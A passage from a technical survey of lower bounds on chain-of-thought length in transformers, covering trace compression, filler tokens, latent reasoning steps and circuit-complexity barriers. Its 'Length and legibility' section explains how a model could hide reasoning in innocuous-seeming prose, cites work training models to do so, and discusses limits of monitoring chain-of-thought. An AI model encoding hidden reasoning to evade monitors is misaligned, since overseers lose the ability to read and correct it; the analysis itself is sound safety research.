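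Reaching the optimum would require knowing in advance how many tokens each question needs. Lee, Che and Peng tested a method in which the model first estimates this number and then uses it as a target length. This method did slightly worse than telling the model not to use proper grammar. They came much closer to the optimum when the model answered immediately and wrote a trace only if a perfect checker found the answer wrong. Real applications rarely have such a checker.

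Token complexity is defined for one question and one model, so another model may need fewer tokens. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet had similar accuracy on the school-level benchmark GSM8K, but the average estimated token complexity was 42 tokens for Haiku and 18 for Sonnet. The lower bounds in the theorems, by contrast, hold for every model of a certain type and describe how the longest necessary trace grows with input size.

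### Compression by training

Training can shorten traces much more than instructions do. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression*, first trained a separate model to pick out the important tokens in mathematical traces, treating each formula as a unit. They then fine-tuned a language model on traces with the other tokens removed. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers with short traces and to penalise traces that were too short to succeed. They compared the results with an earlier method, TokenSkip, on 500 competition-style mathematics problems, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B:

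| Model | Average trace tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,675 | 64.2% |
| TokenSkip, aiming for 20% of the length | 660 | 23.4% |
| New method before reinforcement learning, same aim | 481 | 47.8% |
| New method after reinforcement learning | 452 | 64.8% |

The final model wrote 73% fewer tokens and solved three more problems out of 500. The traces in the last two rows are nearly the same length, but accuracy differs by 17 percentage points, so a trace length that was too short before retraining can be sufficient afterward.

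The savings vary between models. Tang and colleagues applied the first two stages of their method to a 7-billion-parameter model, with a target of 20% of the original length. The traces shrank to about half their original length, and accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 77.2% to 66.0%.

Another approach removes whole steps. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) measures the entropy of each step, which is low when the model is confident about what to write next. Removing up to 80% of the low-entropy steps cut the number of tokens by 16% to 57% without loss of accuracy. This suggests that much of the text was redundant.

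### What a percentage leaves out

None of these reductions conflicts with a linear lower bound, since a trace can be 73% shorter at every input size and still grow linearly. Suppose a model writes $20n$ tokens for an input of size $n$. Method A reduces this to $5n$, which is still linear, and method B reduces it to $100\sqrt{n}$, which is sublinear.

| Input size | Original | Method A | Method B |
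|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

On a benchmark where every input has size 400, both methods save 75%. But only method B would violate a linear bound, and we have to vary the input size to see the difference. We can't do this with mathematics benchmarks, because their questions have no natural size we could increase while keeping the task the same.

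Tomlinson and colleagues recommend testing compression on tasks with different minimum trace lengths and, within each task, at different input sizes. If a task has a linear lower bound, any fixed token budget will eventually be too small as inputs grow. If the minimum grows more slowly than the input, and a model's traces grow faster than that minimum, the possible saving increases with input size.

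Amiri and colleagues came close to such a test when they trained small models on parity. Training worked with about a third of the running-parity steps across input lengths, so the shortest successful trace grew with the input and the possible saving stayed at roughly two thirds. There seems to be no comparable published test of the compression methods developed for large models, though the search for one was brief.

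### Removing the trace during training

The most extreme form of compression removes the trace altogether, and for multiplication this has worked. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) describes a method that starts with complete traces and deletes them gradually over the course of training. Its example is 12 × 34, with all digits in reverse order:

| Stage | Question | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
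| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

The trace contains the partial products 48 and 360, which add up to 408. The model first learns to write them. Training then removes more and more of these six tokens until, at stage 6, the model has to produce the answer directly.

The intermediate steps in a trace show the model how to solve the problem during training, and they serve as a scratchpad when the trained model answers a question. Removing the steps gradually keeps their benefit for training but gives up the scratchpad. The lower bounds concern only the scratchpad, because they hold for any model of the right type, however it learned the task.

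Bai and colleagues examined the internals of a model trained this way, the two-layer transformer that reached 100% accuracy on four-digit products without a trace. They found that it had learned the long-range dependencies that multiplication requires, which standard training does not encourage. A middle digit of the product depends on several pairs of digits from different places in the two numbers, and on carries. The model handles these dependencies within its forward passes instead of in written steps.

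This does not contradict the linear bound for multiplication, which applies even to a single middle digit. Amiri and colleagues proved that bound for unique hard attention, whereas this model uses soft attention. The bound also describes growth as the numbers get longer, and here they always have four digits.

The second reason would apply even to a hard-attention model. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves only 16 products of single digits, and there are at most 100 million possible inputs, so a large enough network could in principle store every answer in a table and need no trace. With 100-digit numbers there are 10,000 products, and the table would need $10^{200}$ entries. The theorem implies that a hard-attention model with a fixed number of layers and heads needs a trace once the numbers are long enough, but the theorem's constant is too small to rule out multiplying four-digit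 numbers without one.

A more relevant experiment would keep the numbers of layers and heads fixed, train models on increasingly long numbers, and measure how much of the trace could be removed at each length. If the same share could be removed at every length, the remaining trace would grow as fast as the original. If models needed no trace at any length tested, that would suggest that the hard-attention bound is a poor guide to trained soft-attention models. Models that succeed at four digits could produce either result.

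## Traces that cannot be read

A model can keep the extra steps of a long trace but leave out the words. Filler tokens, also called pause tokens, are trace tokens with no content, such as a row of dots. They give the model more positions at which to compute. A latent step is a reasoning step that the model passes on as a vector of numbers instead of writing it in words. People can't read either kind of trace, but the two differ greatly in what they let a model compute.

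### Parity with dots

A transformer with unique hard attention can compute the parity of $N$ bits by writing about $N$ meaningful tokens. Amiri and colleagues proved that if it may write only dots before the answer, the number of dots it needs grows faster than any polynomial in $N$.

The dots are the same for every input, so it makes no difference whether the model writes them or receives them with the question. We can therefore treat the $N$ bits and $F$ dots as a single text of length $N+F$ that the model answers in one pass. Without a trace, a hard-attention transformer solves only problems in AC0, and AC0 circuits have low average sensitivity. For a fixed number of layers, it is at most $A(\log_2(N+F))^c$ for some constants $A$ and $c$. Parity has average sensitivity $N$, so

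$$N \le A\,\big(\log_2(N+F)\big)^c, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad F \ge 2^{(N/A)^{1/c}} - N.$$

The right-hand side grows faster than any power of $N$, but $c$ increases with the number of layers, so the bound can be weak for inputs of ordinary length. For 1,000 bits and $A = 1$, the bound is about 3.3 billion dots if $c = 2$, but only 24 if $c = 3$. For a million bits and $c = 3$, it is about $10^{30}$ dots.

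Exponentially many dots are enough to compute parity. In the construction of Amiri and colleagues, each dot's position vector contains a different string of $N$ bits. Three bits need eight dots, one for each string from 000 to 111. In the first layer, attention at each dot detects any input bit that differs from the dot's string. If the input is 101, only the sixth dot matches. In the second layer, the last position attends to that dot, whose position vector already includes the parity of 101.

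For 100 bits, this takes about $10^{30}$ dots, but extra layers reduce the number. We can split the input into ten blocks of ten bits, use 1,024 dots to find the parity of each block, and use another 1,024 to combine the ten results. This takes four layers and about 11,300 dots, compared with 100 tokens for the running-parity trace.

### Dots as gates

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, by London and Kanade, shows that soft-attention transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if their numbers have a constant number of bits, and exactly those in TC0 if they have log precision. Both results are for transformers with a constant number of layers and width that grows like $\log n$.

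Their construction uses the fillers to simulate a circuit, and each filler's position vector assigns it to one gate or one wire. Two transformer layers compute one layer of the circuit. In the first, each wire's filler copies the value of the gate where the wire starts. In the second, each gate's filler adds up the values on its incoming wires, and the feed-forward network turns the sum into the gate's output.

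Without fillers, the model has only $n$ positions. London and Kanade proved that constant-precision transformers then cannot solve every problem in AC0, at least if the weights may differ for each input length. A circuit can simulate such a transformer with at most some fixed power of $n$ gates, and some AC0 problems require more. With log precision, they could not prove that fillers help, because the known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are too weak.

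*Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal on how fillers expand what a transformer can express. The 2025 paper calls the fillers padding, and its result for transformers with averaging hard attention is also TC0.

Parity is outside AC0, so neither a constant-precision transformer nor one with unique hard attention can compute it, even with polynomially many fillers. Some log-precision constructions need no fillers, but training rarely finds them. To test whether fillers make parity easier to learn, London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 to 300 bits. Without fillers, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Letting every position see the whole input kept accuracy near-perfect up to about 200 bits, and adding one filler per input bit to the ordinary decoder worked even better.

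None of these models learned parity from the answers alone. London and Kanade gave each filler a training target, which for filler $j$ was whether the input has at least $j$ ones. For 1 0 1 1, the targets are yes, yes, yes and no. The decoder without fillers couldn't use these targets, because only its last position has access to the whole input, so they trained it on running parities instead. The experiment therefore varies the supervision as well as the presence of fillers.

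Pfau, Merrill and Bowman ran into the same difficulty in 2024. They showed that small transformers can learn to use filler tokens, but only when the training data break the task into steps that can run in parallel, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026).

### More width but no more depth

The theoretical results have a common explanation. Filler tokens let a transformer do more computations in parallel, but one with 40 layers can still do at most 40 in sequence. If it writes 100 tokens of reasoning, it can do up to $40 \times 101 = 4{,}040$ in sequence, because each token is fed back into the bottom layer. A model that generates its own dots makes just as many passes, but every pass outputs the same dot, so no result returns to the bottom layer.

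Fillers can therefore help with triplet matching, where a transformer can use one filler per number to search for that number's partner, in the same pass. If TC0 ≠ NC1, they can't help a log-precision transformer track the order of five objects through a long series of shuffles, because polynomially many fillers leave it within TC0. London and Kanade also proved that fillers can't replace layers in general. For any number of layers, there is a problem that a deeper constant-precision transformer can solve but one with that many layers can't, even with polynomially many fillers.

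In the bandwidth-limited model, fillers don't help even with triplet matching, because the entire suffix can attend to only a fixed number of tokens, however many fillers it contains. In a real transformer, each filler has its own attention heads, so more fillers can bring in more information from the question.

### Fillers in large language models

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the traces of commercial language models with dots and found no benefit. More recent models do benefit, without any special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic problems with five to seven operations and on four-digit multiplication. The models had to answer immediately, either with or without the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Here are some of the results:

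| Model | Arithmetic, without → with fillers | Multiplication, without → with fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

For the models with an asterisk, the researchers couldn't insert the fillers themselves, so selection effects may have influenced the results. Baherwani and colleagues note that fillers improve accuracy much less than a written trace does on the same problems.

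*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler tokens also raised scores on multiple-choice tests by up to 12 percentage points, mostly in smaller models.

Brauer and colleagues found larger gains on some tasks. On small systems of equations, fillers raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences were less effective. Fillers placed before the question did not help. Gains levelled off with more fillers, and very long sequences lowered accuracy again.

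The researchers also examined what the models computed at the filler positions. Solving one of these systems requires a chain of intermediate values, each dependent on the last. The researchers translated the vectors in each layer into the tokens they most resembled. Without fillers, the values appeared in order from lower to higher layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. In a written trace, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. These results are what we would expect if fillers add width but not depth, giving the model more room for the same single-pass computation.

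To check that the answer depends on this computation, Brauer and colleagues copied the data stored at 100 dots during one question into the run for another. Both questions asked for a fact plus a number and differed only in the fact. After the copying, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers for the second. In 13% of cases, the model gave that answer.

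Fillers can help even when the model can't use them to work on the question. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the fillers from attending to anything before them, and the fillers still improved multiplication. They may have helped there by changing how the model distributes its attention. All these tasks have a small, fixed size, so we can't tell from the results how many fillers a model would need as the problems grow.

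### Feeding a vector back

Normally, a model uses the final-layer vector at the last position only to choose the next token. In a latent step, it skips this choice and uses the vector itself as the next input. Special markers usually show where the latent steps begin and end.

Latent steps add sequential computation because each pass starts from the result of the previous one. They can also carry far more information than written tokens. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits.

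| | Filler token | Written token | Latent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a result to the bottom layer | no | yes | yes |
| Most bits it can return | 0 | 16.6 | 65,536 |

### Which bounds cover latent steps

The lower bounds still apply to hard-attention transformers despite the larger capacity of latent steps. The exact count that Barceló and colleagues proved for pointer chasing in a one-layer model covers latent steps too.

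The linear bound for parity, which covers any fixed number of layers, extends to latent steps, although Amiri and colleagues don't discuss them. Their theorem places no limit on the size of the trace vocabulary. There are only $2^N$ inputs of $N$ bits, so at most $2^N$ different vectors can occur at any given step. Giving each vector its own token turns the latent trace into a written one of the same length. The restriction argument also works directly, since it fixes every vector the model computes at the latest position, including the one it would feed back. With hard attention, the tasks that need $\Omega(N)$ written tokens therefore also need $\Omega(N)$ latent steps.

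Peng and colleagues' bound for pointer chasing with one layer of soft attention also carries over. In their proof, Alice and Bob exchange the information needed to compute the heads' outputs, so both can work out the vector that goes back into the model.

It is less clear whether the results for the bandwidth-limited model apply to latent steps. Tomlinson and colleagues limit the trace vocabulary, so their theorems, as stated, don't apply to vectors. The lower-bound proofs don't need this limit, but the model's main assumption, that only a few bits and tokens can pass from earlier to later text, is harder to justify if one token can contain 65,536 bits.

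The conditional result that a log-precision transformer stays within TC0 with $O(\log n)$ trace tokens may not carry over to latent traces, whose steps are vectors instead of tokens. One way to prove the result for written traces is to have a circuit check every possible trace in parallel. For an input of about a million symbols, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, and a vocabulary of two tokens allows about a million traces of that length. If each step is instead a vector with just 20 bits, there are $2^{400}$ possible traces, far too many to check. A short latent trace could therefore be more powerful than a written trace of the same length, but this argument doesn't prove that it is.

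### Searching a graph all at once

Zhu and colleagues claimed in 2025 that a transformer using latent steps can decide whether one node in a graph is reachable from another in as many steps as the graph's diameter, the largest number of edges on a shortest path between any two nodes. The vector in a latent step can represent a whole set of nodes, whereas a written trace can follow one edge at a time.

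Suppose the edges are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, and the search starts at A. At each latent step, soft attention collects all the edges that leave the current set, and the model adds their endpoints. The first step represents the set {A, B, C} and the second {A, B, C, D, E}, so two steps are enough here, while a written breadth-first search copies four edges.

For a graph with $n$ nodes, Zhu and colleagues compared this with a written trace whose length grows like $n^2$, the best known length for transformers with a constant number of layers. For 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 10, that would be 10 steps instead of about a million. But nobody has proved that a written trace must be so long. On graphs with few edges, the breadth-first trace of Amiri and colleagues is much shorter than $n^2$. For soft attention, the only known lower bound is that the trace's length must grow faster than $\log n$,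 and this assumes that reachability is outside TC0.

The advantage also depends on limiting the vocabulary. If every set of nodes had its own token, a model could do the same search in a written trace in the same number of steps. Twenty nodes would already require a vocabulary of about a million tokens, which is impractical, but many of the lower-bound theorems allow it.

The claim doesn't conflict with the linear lower bound for reachability under hard attention. The diameter of the graphs that encode parity grows in proportion to the number of bits, so the latent search also takes a linear number of steps on those graphs.

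### Why compressed steps are hard to learn

Training a model to replace written steps with latent ones often fails on tasks such as arithmetic. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, explain this using the task of computing the parity of a hidden subset of bits. In a written trace, each token is the parity of two earlier tokens. If the model leaves out a step and no latent vector carries its result, the next token depends on four earlier values instead of two.

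They analysed a one-layer transformer with a specialised feed-forward network. When a token depends jointly on $r$ values in a context of length $m$, the useful part of the training signal shrinks like $m^{-r}$. For it to stand out from the noise, the number of training examples must grow at least like

$$m^{2(r-1)},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. For $m = 100$, this is 10,000 when $r = 2$ and $10^{12}$ when $r = 4$. These are growth rates for a simplified model, so they don't predict how many examples a real model needs.

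The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is to train each latent token to match the written step it replaces. On 16-bit parity, this reduced the training steps needed for perfect accuracy from as many as 314,000 to at most 33,400. They then tested it on logic puzzles that take 3 to 10 steps, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B:

| Latent tokens | Accuracy | Speed-up over a written trace |
|---|---|---|
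| Top vector fed back | 45.9% | 7.65 times |
| Learned vectors, the same for every question | 71.4% | 54.4 times |
| Learned vectors trained to match the written steps | 83.9% | 54.4 times |

With a larger model, the last method reached 95.0%, compared with 100% for a written trace. But the learned vectors are trained fillers by the definitions given here, because they are the same for every question. The model can process all of them in one pass, which probably explains the speed-up. The results therefore show that single-pass computation is enough for puzzles of up to ten steps, but they don't show that fed-back vectors can replace a long sequential trace.

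*OneLatent* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2026) feeds a vector back only once per question. Across five benchmarks, the average output fell from 74.62 tokens to 6.78, and average accuracy was 2.21% lower than with a written trace. The losses were mostly in arithmetic. One latent step adds only one pass, so the written trace contained far more steps than the model needed for most of these questions.

Numbers seem to be especially hard to compress. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to replace stretches of its trace with single vectors. On a benchmark of arithmetic word problems with large numbers, compressing arbitrary stretches reduced accuracy from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they left the numbers as tokens and compressed only the rest, accuracy was 51.8%.

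### Length and legibility

A model can meet a lower bound on the number of trace tokens with a trace that nobody can understand. Tokens are arbitrary symbols in the theorems, so the bounds apply equally to a model that tracks parity by writing "cat" and "dog" instead of "even" and "odd". *Thinking Without Words* describes models that reason in special tokens with no human-readable meaning, and every bound for written traces applies to these tokens too.

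With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are $100{,}000^T$ different traces of $T$ tokens, so a trace can carry up to

$$T\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6\,T \text{ bits}.$$

At 16.6 bits per token, 1,000 tokens can carry about 16,600 bits, or roughly two kilobytes. The running parity of 1,000 bits needs only 1,000 of those, one per token. A model could in principle write a story in which each word has two suitable versions, one for "even" and one for "odd". The trace would be long enough for the parity bound and would read like ordinary prose, but its apparent subject would have nothing to do with the computation. Fluent text leaves room for far less than 16.6 bits per word, but this code needs only one. Baherwani and colleagues recount that in 2023, Roger and Greenblatt trained language models to hide reasoning steps in text without readers noticing.

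This matters for proposals to make AI systems safer by reading their traces. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that models often have to put their reasoning into words to solve complex problems, which gives people a chance to monitor it. The lower bounds partly support this argument, since they prove that certain types of model need many steps to solve certain tasks. The results on filler tokens also imply that these can't always replace meaningful ones. But whether the tokens keep their ordinary meanings depends on how developers train the model. And if developers let the model feed vectors back into itself, it can take all the required steps without writing any words.

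Researchers can also look inside the model for hidden intermediate values. Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that lists the tokens most strongly represented at the filler positions and has another language model interpret the list. It recovered the values in 82% to 94% of cases, with no training and no access to the correct values. However, the tasks had one or two clearly defined intermediate values, and a long latent trace may not separate into such distinct values.

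## Why tight bounds exist only for restricted transformer models

The minimum trace length of a task depends heavily on how we model the transformer. The table compares eight tasks under four models. $N$ is the number of bits, letters, digits or numbers in the input, and graphs have $n$ nodes and $m$ edges. "None" means the model needs no trace, and the dash marks a case that none of the papers discussed here covers.

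| Task | Hard attention, one layer | Hard attention, several layers | Bandwidth-limited model | Soft attention, log precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer chasing, $t$ moves | exactly $t$ | $O(t)$; $\Theta(t)$ if $t$ is proportional to the length of the list | at least one token, $O(t)$ | none for fixed $t$ if wide enough; otherwise $O(t)$ |
| Parity | exactly $N$ with one head | $\Theta(N)$ | none | none |
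| Row of five objects | $\Theta(N)$ | $\Theta(N)$ | none | at most $N+1$; more than $O(\log N)$ if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Middle digit of a product | $\Theta(N)$ | $\Theta(N)$ | – | none if wide enough |
| Median, fixed number of bits | $\Theta(N)$ | $\Theta(N)$ | $\Omega(N)$ | none if wide enough |
| Reachability | $\Omega(m)$, $O(m \log n)$ | $\Omega(m)$, $O(m \log n)$ | $\Omega(m)$, $O(n^2)$ | at most quadratic; more than $O(\log n)$ if outside TC0 |
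| Majority | exactly $(N+1)/2$ with one head, for odd $N$ | $\Theta(N)$ | $\Omega(N)$, $O(N \log N)$ | none |
| Triplet matching | $O(N)$ | $O(N)$ | $\Theta(N)$ | none if wide enough |

The hard-attention columns allow a vocabulary of any size. With a vocabulary of polynomial size, the shortest published trace for a product has $O(N \log N)$ tokens. Several upper bounds in the last column assume averaging hard attention.

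The exact counts for parity and majority follow from rank, by the same argument as for the position of the $k$-th 1. Each query fixes at most one bit, so after $N-1$ queries one bit may still be free, which leaves the parity undetermined. A majority is certain only once $(N+1)/2$ bits agree. The linear entry for pointer chasing comes from the graph that encodes parity as a reachability problem. Each node in that graph has at most one outgoing edge, so following the path means following pointers.

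### No fixed order of difficulty

Parity needs a linear trace under hard attention but no trace in the bandwidth-limited model. Majority needs a linear trace in both, but a single soft-attention head can compute it without a trace by averaging the bits. The bandwidth-limited model can solve the five-object task without a trace, but soft attention probably cannot. Reachability is the only task in the table that seems to need a long trace under every model, and for soft attention this depends on a conjecture.

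The order changes because the operation that requires many chain-of-thought tokens differs between models. It is combining many symbols under hard attention, moving many bits across a cut in the bandwidth-limited model, and performing many steps in sequence under soft attention.

The proofs of the linear bounds also limit how much of the input each trace token can handle. Each token uses up at most $c \cdot H \cdot L$ free bits in the hard-attention proof and brings in at most $b$ new symbols in the bandwidth-limited proof. An input of $N$ symbols therefore needs a number of tokens proportional to $N$, and a trace that reads one symbol per token comes within a constant factor of this. Soft attention has no such per-token limit because each head's output depends on every position at once.

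### Inside TC0, width replaces the trace

Kolaitis and Sengupta report a theorem of Li and colleagues that transformers with log precision can solve every problem in TC0 without any chain-of-thought tokens if their width may grow polynomially with the input. Attention is needed only to gather the input into one position. Each position writes its symbol into its own coordinate, and one head averages all the positions, so the last position holds the whole input, scaled down by a factor of $N$. The feed-forward networks can then evaluate a threshold circuit one level of gates at a time, using one coordinate per gate. A constant-depth circuit therefore takes a constant number of layers.

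For the parity of 1,000 bits, the first level would have 1,000 gates, so a vector with a few thousand coordinates is enough. Schoolbook multiplication of two 1,000-bit numbers involves a million products of single bits, so the same method would need vectors far wider than those of real models.

Filler tokens can replace width. London and Kanade's construction assigns a circuit's gates and wires to filler tokens, and if these are included with the question, the model does not have to generate any tokens.

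A lower bound on the number of chain-of-thought tokens needed for parity, multiplication, the median, majority or triplet matching therefore can't hold for soft attention in general. It would have to assume a limit on width and padding, or on the solutions reachable by training.

### Outside TC0, one token is as hard to prove as many

For tasks that theorists believe to be outside TC0, the difficulty is different. Long traces may well be necessary, but proving it would settle a famous open question. Take the row of five objects:

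1. Suppose we prove that no log-precision transformer with a constant number of layers and polynomial width can track the row without a trace.
2. By the theorem of Li and colleagues, such transformers solve every problem in TC0.
3. Tracking the row is therefore not in TC0.
4. It is in NC1, so TC0 and NC1 are different classes.

The first step assumed only that the model needs at least one token. Proving even this would establish a circuit lower bound that researchers have failed to prove for decades. The same steps would separate TC0 from NL if we replaced the row with reachability, and TC0 from P if we replaced it with solving systems of linear equations, which is complete for P.

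For this wide model, the minimum trace length also has a gap. It is zero for problems in TC0 and more than $O(\log N)$ tokens for all others, because traces of $O(\log N)$ tokens keep the model inside TC0. The minimum therefore cannot be, say, five tokens at every large input length, or grow while staying within a constant multiple of $\log N$.

A lower bound is hard to prove because it has to hold for every possible transformer of the given type. Lance Fortnow describes the same difficulty for P versus NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that no set of neural network weights can solve problems such as finding a large group of mutual friends.

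### Why restrictions stop working

The hard-attention proofs use restrictions, which also gave the classic lower bounds against AC0 in the 1980s. It is natural to ask whether a cleverer restriction argument would work for soft attention. Razborov and Rudich found a general reason to doubt it, known as the natural-proofs barrier. They call a proof natural if it relies on a property of functions that meets three conditions:

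- most functions have the property;
- a computer can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's full table of inputs and outputs;
- no function that the circuits in question can compute has it.

The general theorem of Amiri and colleagues relies on a property of this kind, namely that fixing a small fraction of the input never determines the answer. Most functions have this property because a random function is almost never constant on a large set of inputs. The property is also easy to test, since a function of 20 bits has a table of about a million rows and only $3^{20}$ (about 3.5 billion) restrictions, or ways to fix some of the bits, which is less than the square of the table's size.

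This particular property can't work against TC0, because majority has it and is in TC0. The barrier applies to any property that might replace it. *TC0 wires*, an August 2026 entry in a list of open problems, recounts that Naor and Reingold constructed functions in TC0 that may be pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient test can tell them from random functions. If they are pseudorandom, they must have every easily testable property that most functions have, since otherwise the property would serve as a test. A proof that TC0 is weak would then have to work in some other way, because no such property could be absent from all of TC0.

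### What each restriction gives up

Every tight bound in the table avoids the barrier by weakening the transformer until an existing proof method applies.

With unique hard attention, a transformer without chain of thought stays within AC0, where lower bounds can be proved by restrictions, which fix some of the inputs. These proofs hold for any fixed number of layers and unlimited width, but they don't cover attention that averages over positions. Majority therefore looks hard in this model, although a real attention head can approximate it in one step.

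Lower-bound proofs for one-layer models can handle soft attention, because Alice and Bob can exchange a head's partial sums in a short message. But one layer can't do pointer doubling, and adding a second can remove the need for a chain of thought. For example, finding the $k$-th 1 takes $k$ chain-of-thought steps with one layer of hard attention and none with two layers of soft attention.

Chen, Peng and Wu kept soft attention and several layers but limited the width. Their theorem gives no bound on trace length and covers only decoders with astronomically long prompts. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that lower bounds for encoders would imply lower bounds for constant-depth circuits made of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. Restrictions, which fix some of the inputs, can have little effect on such gates. Fixing one input to 0 forces an AND gate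 to output 0, but a majority gate can still output either 0 or 1 after a tenth of its inputs are fixed.

The functions in the bandwidth-limited model can compute anything, so the proofs use no circuit bounds and only count how much information crosses a cut. But no theorem connects the model to transformers, and the model does not allow the accurate averaging that makes majority easy to compute.

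Another restriction is to hold the number of bits of precision constant, while allowing soft attention and any fixed number of layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such a transformer stays within AC0 even with polynomial width and a chain of thought of $O(\log N)$ tokens. Parity and majority are outside AC0, so they need chains that grow faster than $\log N$. This bound is unconditional and covers soft attention, and deployed models do have a constant number of bits. But it depends on the input growing while the precision stays fixed. With 16 bits, a model can in principle represent a count of up to 65,535, so the bound does not rule out answering without a chain of thought on inputs of ordinary length.

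### Guessing the whole trace

For log precision, the corresponding result is that traces of $O(\log N)$ tokens keep a transformer within TC0. The proof replaces the step-by-step trace by a circuit that tries all possible traces at once. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a trace of $k \log_2 N$ tokens, the number of candidates is

$$V^{k \log_2 N} = N^{k \log_2 V},$$

which is polynomial in $N$. The circuit then works as follows:

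1. For every candidate and every place in it, a copy of the transformer's circuit computes the next token from the input and the candidate's earlier tokens.
2. An AND gate for each candidate checks that all these predictions match. Exactly one candidate passes, because the transformer's output is determined by its input.
3. An OR gate passes on the answer that belongs to this candidate.

All the copies run in parallel, so the depth stays constant. This gives the two conditional bounds in the table, for the row of five objects and for reachability.

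For a trace of $(\log_2 N)^2$ tokens, the number of candidate traces grows faster than any polynomial, so TC0 ≠ NC1 does not rule out a trace of this length. A stronger conjecture would give a stronger bound. A trace of $T$ binary tokens gives a circuit with about $2^T$ gates, up to a polynomial factor. If the task needs constant-depth threshold circuits with at least $S$ gates, $T$ must be at least roughly $\log_2 S$.

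This method can't give a linear bound for the row of five objects, whatever conjecture we assume, because constant-depth circuits can solve the problem by brute force with relatively few gates. Given a million shuffles, we can divide them into 10,000 blocks of 100, combine these into 100 larger blocks, and combine those into one. At each of the three levels, the circuit tries every possible combination of 100 results and checks which one is right. It has depth 6 and about $120^{100}$ gates, or $2^{700}$ after rounding up. If the transformer's circuit also has depth 6 or more, no lower bound on circuits could show that the trace needs more than about 700 binary tokens, while the known construction uses a million and one.

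The ceiling falls further as the number of layers grows. A matching lower bound for soft attention would therefore need an argument that uses the order in which the model generates its tokens, because the guessing circuit does not use that order.

The same conversion gives a slightly stronger bound for fixed precision. Circuits in AC0 need exponentially many gates for parity, so the trace must grow at least as fast as a small power of $N$. The exponent shrinks as the number of layers grows. If one pass corresponds to a circuit of depth 6, the bound is $N^{1/7}$, or about 7 tokens for a million bits if we ignore constants.

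### Bounds from running time

An ordinary computer can simulate a transformer, so a problem that no computer can solve quickly must also need a long chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation implies that a problem that takes $T(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$, with $T(n)$ well above $n^2$, needs at least about $\sqrt{T(n)}$ tokens.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, shows that a machine can solve more problems when it has more time. For example, some problem is solvable in about $n^6$ steps but not in substantially fewer. A transformer needs at least about $n^3$ tokens to solve it, and $n^6$ tokens are enough because the transformer can imitate the machine step by step. These bounds hold for soft attention with log precision and don't depend on any conjecture, but they are far from tight because the upper bound is the square of the lower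 bound.

Tomlinson and colleagues give a simpler version that divides the running time by $n^2$, assuming that a forward pass takes $O(n^2)$ steps. That assumption holds only while the trace is not much longer than the input, and in that range Merrill and Sabharwal's bound is stronger. Tomlinson and colleagues also prove that neither version applies to the bandwidth-limited model, because a Turing machine can't always simulate a model whose functions may be uncomputable.

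Memory gives another bound. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a computer can simulate a trace of $t$ tokens with about $t + \log n$ cells of memory, because it only has to store the tokens and can recompute everything else when needed. A problem that requires $n^3$ cells therefore requires about $n^3$ tokens. Similarly, transformers with linear traces can recognise only context-sensitive languages, a large class that contains every language recognisable with linear memory.

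Some natural tasks do have unconditional bounds of this kind, but those tasks are extremely hard. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in chess generalised to an $n \times n$ board takes exponential time. A transformer that always answers correctly must therefore write exponentially long traces, even with soft attention.

The method fails for everyday problems because we lack strong lower bounds on their running time. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that hardly any unconditional lower bounds for specific problems in P go beyond linear time. A linear bound is useless here because a single forward pass already takes quadratic time.

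### Context-free languages

Merrill and Sabharwal derived a conditional bound for recognising context-free languages, which are those that a grammar with nested phrases can describe, such as arithmetic formulas with brackets. If a transformer could recognise all of them with a chain of thought of linear length, then a Turing machine could do so in about $n^2$ steps. No known algorithm is that fast. The best ones, which go back to Valiant in 1975, take about $n^\omega$ steps, where $\omega$ is the exponent of matrix multiplication.

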